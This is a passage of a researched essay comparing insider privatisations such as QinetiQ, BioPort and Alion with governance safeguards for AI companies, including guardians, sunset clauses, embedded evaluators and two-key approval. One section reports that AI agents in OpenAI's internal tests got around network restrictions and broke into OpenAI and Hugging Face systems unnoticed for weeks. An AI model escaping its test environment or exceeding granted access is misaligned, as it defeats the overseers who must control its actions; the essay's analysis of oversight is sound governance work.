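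QinetiQ's board had argued strongly for an immediate stock market listing instead of a private equity deal, and Chisholm told the National Audit Office that he had warned about managers making large returns from private equity. The ministry knew of this risk and still approved the scheme.

To protect the sensitive work, the ministry kept a special share that let it veto any transaction it thought would give someone unacceptable influence over QinetiQ, contrary to Britain's defence interests. QinetiQ also had to report possible conflicts between advising the ministry on equipment and selling equipment to it, and it reported more than 310 in the first five years. In 43% of those cases the two sides set up a firewall, with separate teams and computer systems, and in another 21% QinetiQ dropped the work. The National Audit Office thought the system appeared to be working, but noted that nobody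 outside QinetiQ checked the firewalls.

The reviews led to recommendations but no new law. The National Audit Office advised departments to stop managers from discussing incentives with bidders until the department had chosen a preferred bidder and agreed the main principles. It also suggested capping managers' returns and keeping non-executive directors out of incentive schemes. Two of QinetiQ's non-executive directors had invested £100,000 between them and made more than £800,000. Much later, HM Treasury's *Asset sale disclosures* set out what departments should tell Parliament about whether a sale was good value, partly in response to the two bodies' recommendations on asset sales.

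### BioPort and the only anthrax vaccine

From 1970 the state of Michigan held the only American licence to make anthrax vaccine, which it produced at a laboratory in Lansing. The laboratory lost money, and by 1996 the state was planning to sell it. According to the Department of Defense, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave notice in March 1997 that it intended to revoke the licence.

Michigan changed its rules so that insiders could buy the state vaccine laboratory. The state constitution bars state officers from contracts with the state that would cause a substantial conflict of interest. The Michigan Legislature's *Sale of State Vaccine Laboratory* (1999) explains that a 1996 law explicitly allowed the laboratory's employees to bid. The law also exempted employees from the state's ethics act if they took a job with a potential buyer, as long as they gave written notice first. According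 to the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank that favours privatisation, many employees wanted the sale, and some demonstrated at the state capitol against delays.

The same law, the Michigan Legislature's *The Michigan Biologic Products Institute Transfer Act* (1996), included several protections for Michigan and its employees. The state needed an independent opinion that the price was fair, and its auditor general had to review the sale process. The buyer had to keep staff on for at least a year and give Michigan preferential access to its vaccines. The law gave no similar right to the Pentagon, which needed the anthrax vaccine for its troops, although the Pentagon's existing contracts passed to the buyer.

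The buyer was BioPort, a new company that the businessman Fuad El-Hibri and the retired admiral William Crowe set up in 1998, according to the Corporate Research Project's *Problematic Protection*. The laboratory's director, Robert Myers, and other managers joined them. Managers who expect to join a buyer have a reason to make a laboratory look less valuable, or at least not to argue for a higher price, and disclosing that conflict to the seller does not remove it.

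An accounting firm valued the laboratory at no more than $10.5 million. Lingg Brewer, a state legislator who opposed the sale, put it at up to $78 million because no other company could legally make the vaccine, the Mackinac Center reports. BioPort bought it for $25 million. *Contract Management* (Rodrigues, 1999), testimony to Congress from its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reports that only $3.25 million of that was cash. BioPort owed Michigan another $12.15 million in notes, and the remaining $9.6 million depended on other obligations, including a percentage of future sales.

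BioPort was in financial trouble within a year. Renovations had put production about five months behind schedule, and Rodrigues blamed the cash shortage on an "overly optimistic business plan". The company expected to lose more in 1999 than the state-owned laboratory had lost in any year from 1993 to 1996. It asked the Pentagon for advance payments and prices several times higher than those in its contract, while offering about 3 million fewer doses. Pentagon auditors thought the proposed price was overstated and found BioPort's accounting system inadequate.

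The Pentagon nevertheless raised the contract price substantially and advanced BioPort $18.7 million without interest, because it feared that its vaccination programme might otherwise end, according to GAO's *Contract Management* (2000). It had no other supplier, and letting BioPort go bankrupt and dealing with whoever bought the factory could have delayed the vaccine even longer. BioPort's owners had therefore put down $3.25 million for a company that the government could hardly allow to collapse.

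In October 2001, after letters containing anthrax began to infect Americans, BioPort still could not ship new vaccine. The FDA had held back shipments since 1998 over quality control, and the Pentagon had drastically cut its plan to vaccinate the armed forces, according to Salon's *The anthrax vaccine scandal* (2001). The FDA approved the renovated factory in January 2002.

The insiders inherited this dependence. Michigan had been the only supplier for decades, and its factory was failing before they bought it. The Pentagon was already paying for renovations, and might have had to rescue the laboratory even if the state had kept it. But the sale gave private owners a monopoly without first making them prove that they could run the laboratory. The price review did not cover whether BioPort had enough money to survive a delay, which a nuclear regulator, for instance, would have checked before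 approving the buyer.

The government responded by looking for a second vaccine, but found it hard to replace its existing supplier even though it was willing to spend heavily. The National Institutes of Health began the effort in 2002, according to GAO's *Project Bioshield*, and the government later gave VaxGen a contract worth nearly $880 million. It cancelled the contract in 2006 after VaxGen missed a deadline for a clinical trial. Meanwhile BioPort, which had renamed itself Emergent BioSolutions, won a $122.7 million contract for 5 million doses, according to the Washington Examiner's *Costly program with a shady past*.

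### Alion and the employees' debt

The staff who bought Alion Science and Technology put their retirement savings at risk. Alion began as the defence research business of the IIT Research Institute, a nonprofit linked to the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago. In December 2002 its employees bought the business for roughly $127 million through an employee stock ownership plan. They moved about $26 million of those savings into the plan, which bought Alion shares at $10 each. Alion borrowed most of the rest, some of it from the seller.

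At first the purchase looked like a success. Alion won more government work and bought other contractors, and by 2007 appraisers valued its shares at more than $40. But it had paid for much of this growth with debt, including $250 million of notes issued in 2007 at an interest rate above 10%.

An employee-owned company also has to buy back the shares of people who leave or retire. The better the company does, the more those shares cost. If 100 employees with $200,000 of shares each retire, the company needs $20 million, which it can't also use to repay lenders. Alion had to buy back shares and repay lenders after federal contracting became harder, and the appraised value of its shares fell year after year.

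Alion refinanced in 2014 on terms that gave lenders a claim on much of its equity. The private equity firm Veritas Capital took it over in 2015, which ended employee ownership. By then the shares had lost most of their value. In 2021 Veritas sold Alion to the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls for $1.65 billion, so the business had survived and later prospered, but the gains went to its new owners.

Alion kept doing defence research. The Pentagon lost little from the change of owner, and the nonprofit got its price. Employees who had invested near the peak or kept their shares too long suffered most. The case attracted much less public attention than QinetiQ or BioPort and led to no comparable reform.

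### California's health plans

California's nonprofit health plans grew with the help of tax exemptions, and many became for-profit companies in the 1980s and 1990s. A converting plan had to give the value of its assets to charity. Because it had no shareholders or market price, its managers proposed that value. They often planned to own part of the new company, so a lower valuation would make their own shares worth more.

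Early conversions cost the insiders very little. PacifiCare settled its debt to charity in 1984 for a few hundred thousand dollars, and investors valued the company at tens of millions when it listed the following year. Growth after the conversion may explain some of the difference, but a year is a short time for a company's value to rise that much.

By 1992 state officials were bargaining harder. Health Net eventually gave a new charity, the California Wellness Foundation, $300 million plus 80% of its equity, more than twice what its managers first offered. The managers bought the other 20% for about $1.5 million, and within four years it was worth more than $100 million.

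The foundation's shares carried no votes, so the managers gained control of Health Net with a fifth of the equity. The foundation benefited if the company grew but had no say in how the company treated patients. OpenAI's restructuring was nearly the reverse, since its charity ended up with 26% of the shares and the right to choose the directors.

In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of WellPoint's shares to the public. It argued that it owed nothing to charity because the parent remained a nonprofit. After consumer groups and legislators objected, Blue Cross offered $100 million, and in 1996 two new foundations received more than $3 billion.

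California responded with a law that requires a health plan giving up nonprofit status to pass its full fair market value to a charity independent of the plan. Many other states adopted similar rules. These rules protect the charity's money, but they do not guarantee that the new company will serve patients as the nonprofit did.

### Insider privatisation in Russia and China

Russia's privatisation of 1992 to 1994 gave insiders control of thousands of state companies. The workers and managers of a company could choose to buy 51% of its voting shares at 1.7 times their book value. High inflation had made book values almost meaningless, so the price was very low. About three-quarters of companies chose this option. Workers usually held more shares than managers, but they were poorly organised and depended on the managers for their jobs, so managers generally kept control.

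The government accepted this partly because insiders could have blocked privatisation if offered less. That political bargain may have been the only one available, but many of the companies then changed too slowly.

Simeon Djankov and Peter Murrell (2002) reviewed more than 100 studies of former communist countries in *Enterprise Restructuring in Transition*. They found that privatisation to outsiders produced about 50% more restructuring than privatisation to insiders. Restructuring here means changes such as higher productivity, sales or profitability. Worker ownership was harmful in Russia and most other former Soviet republics. Among outside owners, investment funds, foreign investors and other large shareholders produced more than ten times as much restructuring as scattered individuals.

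These results look worse for insiders than the evidence on Western buy-outs, where a private equity firm and lenders usually monitored the managers. Russian managers often had neither monitoring them, and courts and stock markets gave other shareholders little protection.

China restricted management buy-outs after a public argument in 2004, when the economist Larry Lang accused the managers of several well-known companies of taking state assets cheaply. In April 2005 the government barred managers from buying the state's shares in large state-owned companies and in listed ones. Managers could still buy small and medium-sized companies, but they could not help set the price or choose the appraisers, and they had to compete with other buyers on equal terms. They could not borrow from the company or pledge its assets to pay for it. These rules went further than the advice that followed QinetiQ,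 because they kept managers out of the whole sale process, not just the early talks about pay.

### Which lessons carry over to AI companies?

Managers can have a conflict of interest long before anyone names a price. DERA's managers recommended private investment five years before the sale to Carlyle. A nonprofit board or trust that oversees an AI company faces a similar problem when the company's managers say it can't survive without a new structure. They may be right, as DERA's managers probably were about the shrinking research budget. But someone without a stake in the outcome needs to check their claim, ideally while other options are still open.

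A seller that cannot value a company should also keep a share in its growth. The Ministry of Defence accepted a low price in 2003 but still made most of the money because it kept a stake, and Health Net's foundation did well for the same reason. The OpenAI Foundation's shares and warrant give it similar protection. The cases are less useful as a guide to control. Health Net's foundation held plenty of shares but had no votes. The Ministry of Defence kept specific powers over the work it cared about, which is the better model for an AI company whose former owner cares about safety as well as money.

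The lesson about price applies poorly to Anthropic, whose founders gained their votes without buying a public or charitable asset. A review like the National Audit Office's would have found no cheap sale to criticise, even though control had moved. Alion's damaging loans aren't a direct parallel either, because the largest AI companies are too expensive for their insiders to buy with debt. But Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing could do similar damage, since it has to meet them even if it holds back a profitable model.

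BioPort's bargaining power came from being the only supplier. Several companies make powerful AI models, so a government that depends on one can often switch to another, as the Trump administration tried to do when it ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. If one company pulled far ahead, its customers could become as dependent on it as the Pentagon was on BioPort. By then, the government would need the company's controllers too much to remove them if they proved unsuitable.

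The Ministry of Defence could also keep DERA's most sensitive work in the public sector and sell the rest. An AI company would be much harder to divide this way, because the model that writes a customer's software may also be able to help with a cyberattack.

The FDA's role at BioPort may matter more than any of the sale terms. The agency kept doubtful vaccine from being shipped even when the Pentagon badly wanted it and the company needed the revenue, and it had been just as willing to threaten the factory's licence when Michigan owned the factory. California's and New York's AI laws do not require a licence for each new model, so the public has to rely much more on whoever controls the company.

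## Which safeguards have been proposed, and would they work?

Researchers, lawyers and campaigners have proposed at least eight ways to restrain the people who control an AI company. Some would let outsiders overrule those people's decisions, while others would only make the decisions easier to see. None would reliably work if staff revolted and could take their work elsewhere. A few could stop founders from selling the company against its guardians' wishes, if nobody can remove the guardians first.

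### The "who can say no" test

In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow down, and Sam Altman agreed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks who could make the companies slow down. It defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time to make a difference. Those people must also answer for failing to act. Someone who can only warn, audit or publish has no control under this definition.

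One proposal is for every AI company to answer three questions publicly. Who inside the company can stop a model's training or release, and who is accountable for going ahead? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

An adequate answer must include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a way to stop that someone has used or tested (or an admission that nobody has). "Our safety committee oversees every release" would fail. A company would pass if it said that a named officer has been able to halt any release since 1 March, and that outsiders watched her test the procedure in June. It would also have to report her record, for example that she has reviewed 40 decisions, changed six and stopped none. The number of changed decisions is more informative than the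 number of stops, because frequent stops could mean careful supervision or careless work beforehand.

Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the idea, but their test is useful even without such a tool. It suggests four questions about any safeguard: who holds the power, what do they know, who could remove them, and have they ever used that power? The last question matters because people may hesitate to use even a strong power. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

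### Can mission guardians do too much?

Critics usually complain that mission guardians give in to investors and staff. Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that guardians can also go too far, damaging the company and defeating their own purpose. A goal such as benefiting humanity is so open-ended that no contract can reward guardians for achieving it. If investors cannot dismiss the guardians either, nobody can correct a bad judgement before it does harm.

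Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. In 2021 its independent directors tried to end sales in the territories that Israel controls, and as a result the Israeli licensee gained permanent rights to the business. They held nine of the eleven board seats, but Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran everything except the brand and the social mission. Israeli law did not let the licensee refuse customers in the territories while selling in Israel, so the directors could end those sales only if Ben & Jerry's left Israel altogether.

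The independent directors then lost their seats. Unilever separated its ice-cream brands into a new company, Magnum, in 2025. Magnum limited the independent directors to nine years of service, including years already served, which removed the chair and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By January 2026 only the owner's two appointees remained, and the former directors were challenging the changes in court.

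Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors acted at least partly out of concern for safety, but Altman stayed, and researchers with a reputation for caution later left to start competitors. In both cases the guardians hurt or endangered investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter expect few companies to copy the arrangement. Gioino notes that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati copied it when they founded their own companies.

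The best reply is that the directors who served as guardians at Ben & Jerry's had too little power. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) describes the danger as an unchecked parent company. The directors could not control the announcement of their own decision. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in Israel against their wishes. They sued over the transfer to the licensee only after it had closed. They did get results when Unilever listened. By their account, it dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after they objected.

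The damage to Unilever is also hard to measure. Its shares lost almost $10 billion in value around the time of the announcement, but the company published disappointing results in the same week. Gioino reports that state pension funds sold almost $1 billion of their Unilever holdings, which was less than 1% of Unilever's value.

This reply works less well for OpenAI, whose directors had full legal control of the business but still lost because they could not keep its researchers or Microsoft's support. Legal power was also not enough for Ben & Jerry's directors, who did not control the company's staff or trademarks.

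There are also only three companies to study, and researchers can't count the disasters that guardians quietly prevent. Ben & Jerry's went two decades without an open conflict, and Fried and Reiter accept that such arrangements may work for a long time, or indefinitely. They have shown that guardians can make things worse, but not that guardians usually do. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

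Their preferred remedy is a "kill switch", the rule that lets a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders end the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power. They expect the trustees to back down before anyone uses it. They admit that the switch makes the trustees less able to protect the public, but doubt investors would use it if humanity were really in danger.

That depends on investors recognising the danger. The usual reason for having guardians is that investors may be unwilling to recognise it, because doing so would cost them money. Fried and Reiter were also writing in May 2026, before Anthropic created the founder share. If the founder share counts towards the required majority, investors can no longer use the switch without the founders' support, and the people the trustees oversee would have most of the say over whether the trustees stay.

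Some guardians who choose their own successors have lasted much longer. A trust chooses the directors of the chocolate maker Hershey, but the trust funds a school, so it benefits when Hershey makes money. Guardians of an AI company cannot be as closely aligned with investors if their job is sometimes to refuse a profit.

### Does a company's legal structure help?

Weiss calls arrangements like those at OpenAI and Anthropic "aligned structuring", in which a start-up divides votes and profits so that decisions about AI put the public interest first. It can give control to outsiders with no financial stake, cap its owners' profits, or choose a legal form that lets directors give profit less weight. Weiss thinks such a structure is worth encouraging only if it changes the company's decisions without driving away the money and staff the company needs.

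Outside guardians can fix a conflict of interest, but they may know too little. Suppose a test suggests that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A founder with $20 billion in shares might understand the result but want to play it down. A trustee with no shares has no such motive, but may not be able to tell whether the test was any good. Weiss argues that removing the financial interest fixes the conflict but not the lack of knowledge, and that founders may sometimes be better judges of safety.

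Weiss also thinks an unusual legal form adds little. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly say it will help shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Weiss therefore advises regulators to look at who actually has power over a company, including through control of its money, computers and expertise.

Weiss is right about informal power, as the events of 2023 showed. The warning about money looks weaker after Anthropic's listing, in which investors put about $107 billion into the company even though they cannot choose most of its board. But few start-ups are growing as fast as Anthropic, and those that aren't may not get such terms.

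A more radical idea is to have no shareholders. Adrian Tate and Christian Stadler proposed this on Warwick Business School's website just after the OpenAI crisis. They favour the company limited by guarantee, a British form that has members instead of shareholders. Members receive no dividends and promise to pay a small sum if the company fails. Nobody can buy control because there are no shares for sale. Tate and Stadler suggest admitting as members only people with experience of governance or a record of community work. The health insurer BUPA uses this form, as does the group that owns NAG, the software company Tate runs.

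The members would hold the final power, but they would probably know little about AI. If the board decides who becomes a member, insiders could fill the membership with friends.

Raising money is a bigger problem. OpenAI began as a nonprofit without shareholders, and its directors soon decided that donations would not pay for their plans. Lenders could finance some data centres, but they would want steady income and set their own conditions. Without shares, staff would have no share price to protect in a crisis, but competitors could easily offer them more. The form might suit a laboratory funded by a government or a very rich charity, but it is unlikely to suit a company that has to raise tens of billions of dollars from investors.

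### Sunset clauses and founders' successors

Under a sunset clause, the founders' extra votes end on a set date, so the safeguard doesn't depend on anyone's courage or expertise. It is weakest just before that date, when the founders still have enough votes to change the rules. Cloudflare's founders tried to preserve their majority when they were months from losing it. A stronger clause would let founders extend their extra votes only with the other shareholders' consent.

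The expiry date is also difficult to choose. The Council of Institutional Investors favours seven years or less. If Anthropic had adopted a seven-year clause, its founder share would end in November 2033. But the leading AI companies expect AI to run their whole research process by 2027 or 2028. If they are right, the founders would keep control through the most dangerous years and lose it afterward. A two-year limit would avoid this but would give the founders little protection from impatient investors. A company could instead have the founders' votes lapse when one of its models passes an agreed threshold, unless the guardians renew them.

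The clause must also specify who gets the votes next. At Anthropic, the ordinary Class A shareholders would decide general matters once the founder share ended. This would make bad leaders easier to replace, but it would also give more power to the investors the founders say they are protecting the mission from.

A narrower safeguard would limit how founders pass on their votes. Anthropic's founders can name their successors in a confidential list. The company could publish the names, let the trustees approve or reject them, or ban successors entirely. A ban would eventually end the founders' control, but until then fewer and fewer people would direct the same votes. Letting the trustees approve successors would avoid that concentration, provided the founders could not easily remove the trustees.

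### Separate boards and published agreements

Two of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, do not sit on the company's board. They can judge the company's decisions without having helped make them, but they hear less about its work than the board's full members do.

Fried and Reiter point out that directors who sit on both boards also have a reason to seek higher profits. They decide which causes receive the Foundation's money, so they have more to give away if the company's profits rise. Someone who sat only on the company's board would not have this temptation, but might feel less attached to the Foundation's mission.

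Two directors are too few to control the Foundation's board. Kolter's safety committee can halt a release by itself, but it is not publicly known to have done so. The arrangement would meet more of Rosenbacke and colleagues' test if OpenAI published how many company decisions the committee had changed.

Publishing agreements would show who already has power, though it would not give anyone new power. For example, an earlier version of Anthropic's charter required some decisions to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the one director whom preferred shareholders chose. The Trust's four directors made up only 57% of the seven-member board, so they could not take those decisions alone. But the list of decisions was in an agreement with investors that Anthropic had not published. loops found that the charter in force in October 2026 no longer contained this rule, although the investors'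 agreement probably still gave the preferred shareholders' director some powers.

A company can publish such documents without waiting for its rivals or for a new law. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a "governance map" that sets out who holds each important power, who can override them, and whom the company must tell about an override. The map would reveal little about the company's technology, but it could show hostile outsiders whom to pressure. This is the cheapest of the eight safeguards, and companies have few good reasons to refuse it, but it cannot prevent a transfer of control by itself.

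### Dissent, staff votes and joint approval

Employees usually learn of a danger before directors do. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the protection employees need to the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker can pull to stop production without punishment. At an AI company, an employee who objected to a decision would describe the problem in writing before the decision was made. The employee's pay and promotion could not depend on the decision going ahead, and only an outside supervisor would know the employee's name. A manager who overruled the warning would have to sign that decision.

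Some staff already object in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and stayed in his job. This suggests Anthropic tolerates a good deal of criticism, at least from senior people, but neither man had the power to stop a project.

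Staff could also have a formal vote. Anthropic's Class E stock already gives employees votes on limited matters, according to NDTV Profit. Employees understand the technology much better than most trustees, but many of them own very valuable company shares and are loyal to the company's leaders. OpenAI's staff used their collective power against the guardians. It would therefore be safer to let a single employee force the board to consider a danger than to let a majority overrule the board.

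Joint approval is meant to prevent a leader from misusing the company's own AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that irreversible decisions need "two keys", as launching a nuclear weapon does. One example might be letting AI agents run outside their test environment. A company could also require two approvals before anyone gives a model instructions that colleagues cannot see. The two people must not depend on the same boss, because a chief executive who can dismiss both effectively controls both approvals.

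The keyholders also have to understand what they are approving. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems at OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. No person directed the individual steps. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not grasp its importance until an audit in July. Two people could easily have approved those tests without knowing what the agents would do.

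Joint approval is therefore a better check on a dishonest leader than on an unpredictable AI. It could also cover only a short list of actions, because a company with tens of thousands of agents can't have two people approve every task. For other actions, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date.

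### Evaluators and regulators

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

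These evaluators can learn more than almost any other outsider, but they cannot stop a model. Anthropic compares them to examiners inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three things the evaluators lack: the bank does not control their pay, they can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and they can act, for example by blocking a dividend.

They would turn evaluators into supervisors through a contract. AI companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would pay the supervisors from it. The supervisors could stop a short list of actions:

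- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a test environment

The supervisors would also measure how long each new model took to build and how long it took to check. If the company started training the next model before anyone had resolved serious problems with the last one, they would record a growing backlog. A rule written in advance could make the company wait until the backlog was gone.

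A contract is a weak safeguard because a company can leave it when stopping becomes expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervision also began by agreement, when New York's banks let their clearing house examine them. But the clearing house could expel a bank that failed its examination, while the evaluators cannot take away anything an AI company needs. Cloud providers and insurers could withhold their services from unsupervised companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that only a law would bind a company that refused to take part.

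A law could also require a regulator to approve anyone taking control of an AI company, and the company could not cancel that power. Regulators of banks and nuclear plants have used such a power for decades. The regulator would rely on what applicants disclosed and what it could find out itself, so it would need staff who understood AI as well as finance. An elected government could replace the regulator's leaders, which would make them accountable but also let politicians punish a company they disliked. The United Kingdom has a similar power over AI companies, but its decisions are based on national security rather than the controller's competence or honesty.

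Approval happens when control changes hands, but a suitable owner can become unsuitable years later. Embedded supervisors could notice that change, and a regulator with continuing powers could then act.

### A staff revolt and a forced sale

When Anthropic's shares began trading, three years after Altman's dismissal, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who can say no when profit and mission conflict. Two hypothetical cases test the safeguards. In the first, a board dismisses the chief executive for hiding safety results, and 90% of the staff threaten to join a competitor. In the second, founders with most of the votes want to sell the company to a reckless buyer, and the guardians object.

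| Safeguard | Staff revolt | Sale the guardians oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Mission guardians | Keep their legal power but probably give way | Hold, if they can refuse before the deal closes and nobody can remove them first |
| Sunset clause and limits on successors | No effect | Help only if the founders' votes have already ended |
| Directors on only one board | May resist for longer | Hold if they are a majority |
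| Published agreements | Little effect | Show everyone whose consent the buyer needs |
| Protected dissent | Gives the board evidence to show the staff | Brings out objections but cannot stop the deal |
| Joint approval | Limits misuse of AI during the crisis | Stops one person from handing over a model early |
| Embedded evaluators | Can confirm or contradict the board's account | Can warn but not stop |
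| Approval of new controllers | No effect, unless it covers new directors | Holds if the regulator finds the buyer unfit |

No safeguard can make people work for a leader they reject, but better evidence might change some minds. In 2023 the OpenAI board's case rested heavily on a secret memo with claims its author had not fully checked. If dissent had been protected, the board could have had warnings that several people had written down at the time. Evaluators already inside the company could have told the staff whether those warnings were sound. This would not persuade employees who mainly feared for their shares, but the board might need to keep only enough staff to run the company.

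The staff's threat to leave also depends on whether they can find a less restrictive employer. Fried and Reiter observe that if only one or two companies have guardians, their competitors will take up whatever those companies refuse to do. If every large developer had supervisors who could halt a dangerous release, researchers who resigned could not escape the restriction by changing employers. An industry-wide rule would therefore help more in a staff revolt than stronger guardians at one company.

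However, making boards immune to pressure from their staff would be a mistake. The next board might dismiss a careful chief executive for a bad reason, and employees might then be the only people able to reverse the decision. Evidence that both the board and employees can check helps whether or not a dismissal is justified.

Law matters more in a sale than in a revolt because the buyer needs valid consent. In a dispute that came close to testing this, Ben & Jerry's directors objected when Unilever transferred the Israeli business, but the transfer had closed by the time they sued. Their later settlement included money for human rights groups, but the licensee kept the business. Guardians therefore need to be able to refuse a deal before it closes.

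The OpenAI Foundation can refuse a sale of the company, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, and some of them might favour the deal. The veto would be much stronger if a majority of the Foundation's directors were not on the company's board.

At Anthropic, the founder share carries 50.1% of the general votes, but a merger also needs the board's approval, so the Trust's four directors can refuse it. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter examined in spring 2026, however, the Trust was entitled to only five days' notice of certain major deals. The Trust could replace a wavering director in that time, but it would have very little time to judge a merger.

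The founders could also try to remove the Trust first and sell afterward. The blogger thezvi concluded that they could do this with their employees' support. If so, the Trust can block a sale only while employees support it, and a high price might lead them to side with the founders, since many own shares. Anthropic could reduce this danger by delaying any vote to remove the Trust by a year, so that the founders could not use it to push through a deal already on offer.

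A regulator could reject a buyer even if the founders, staff and trustees all wanted the sale. The United States has no regulator with this power when the buyer of an AI company is American, and British ministers could reject a buyer only on national security grounds.
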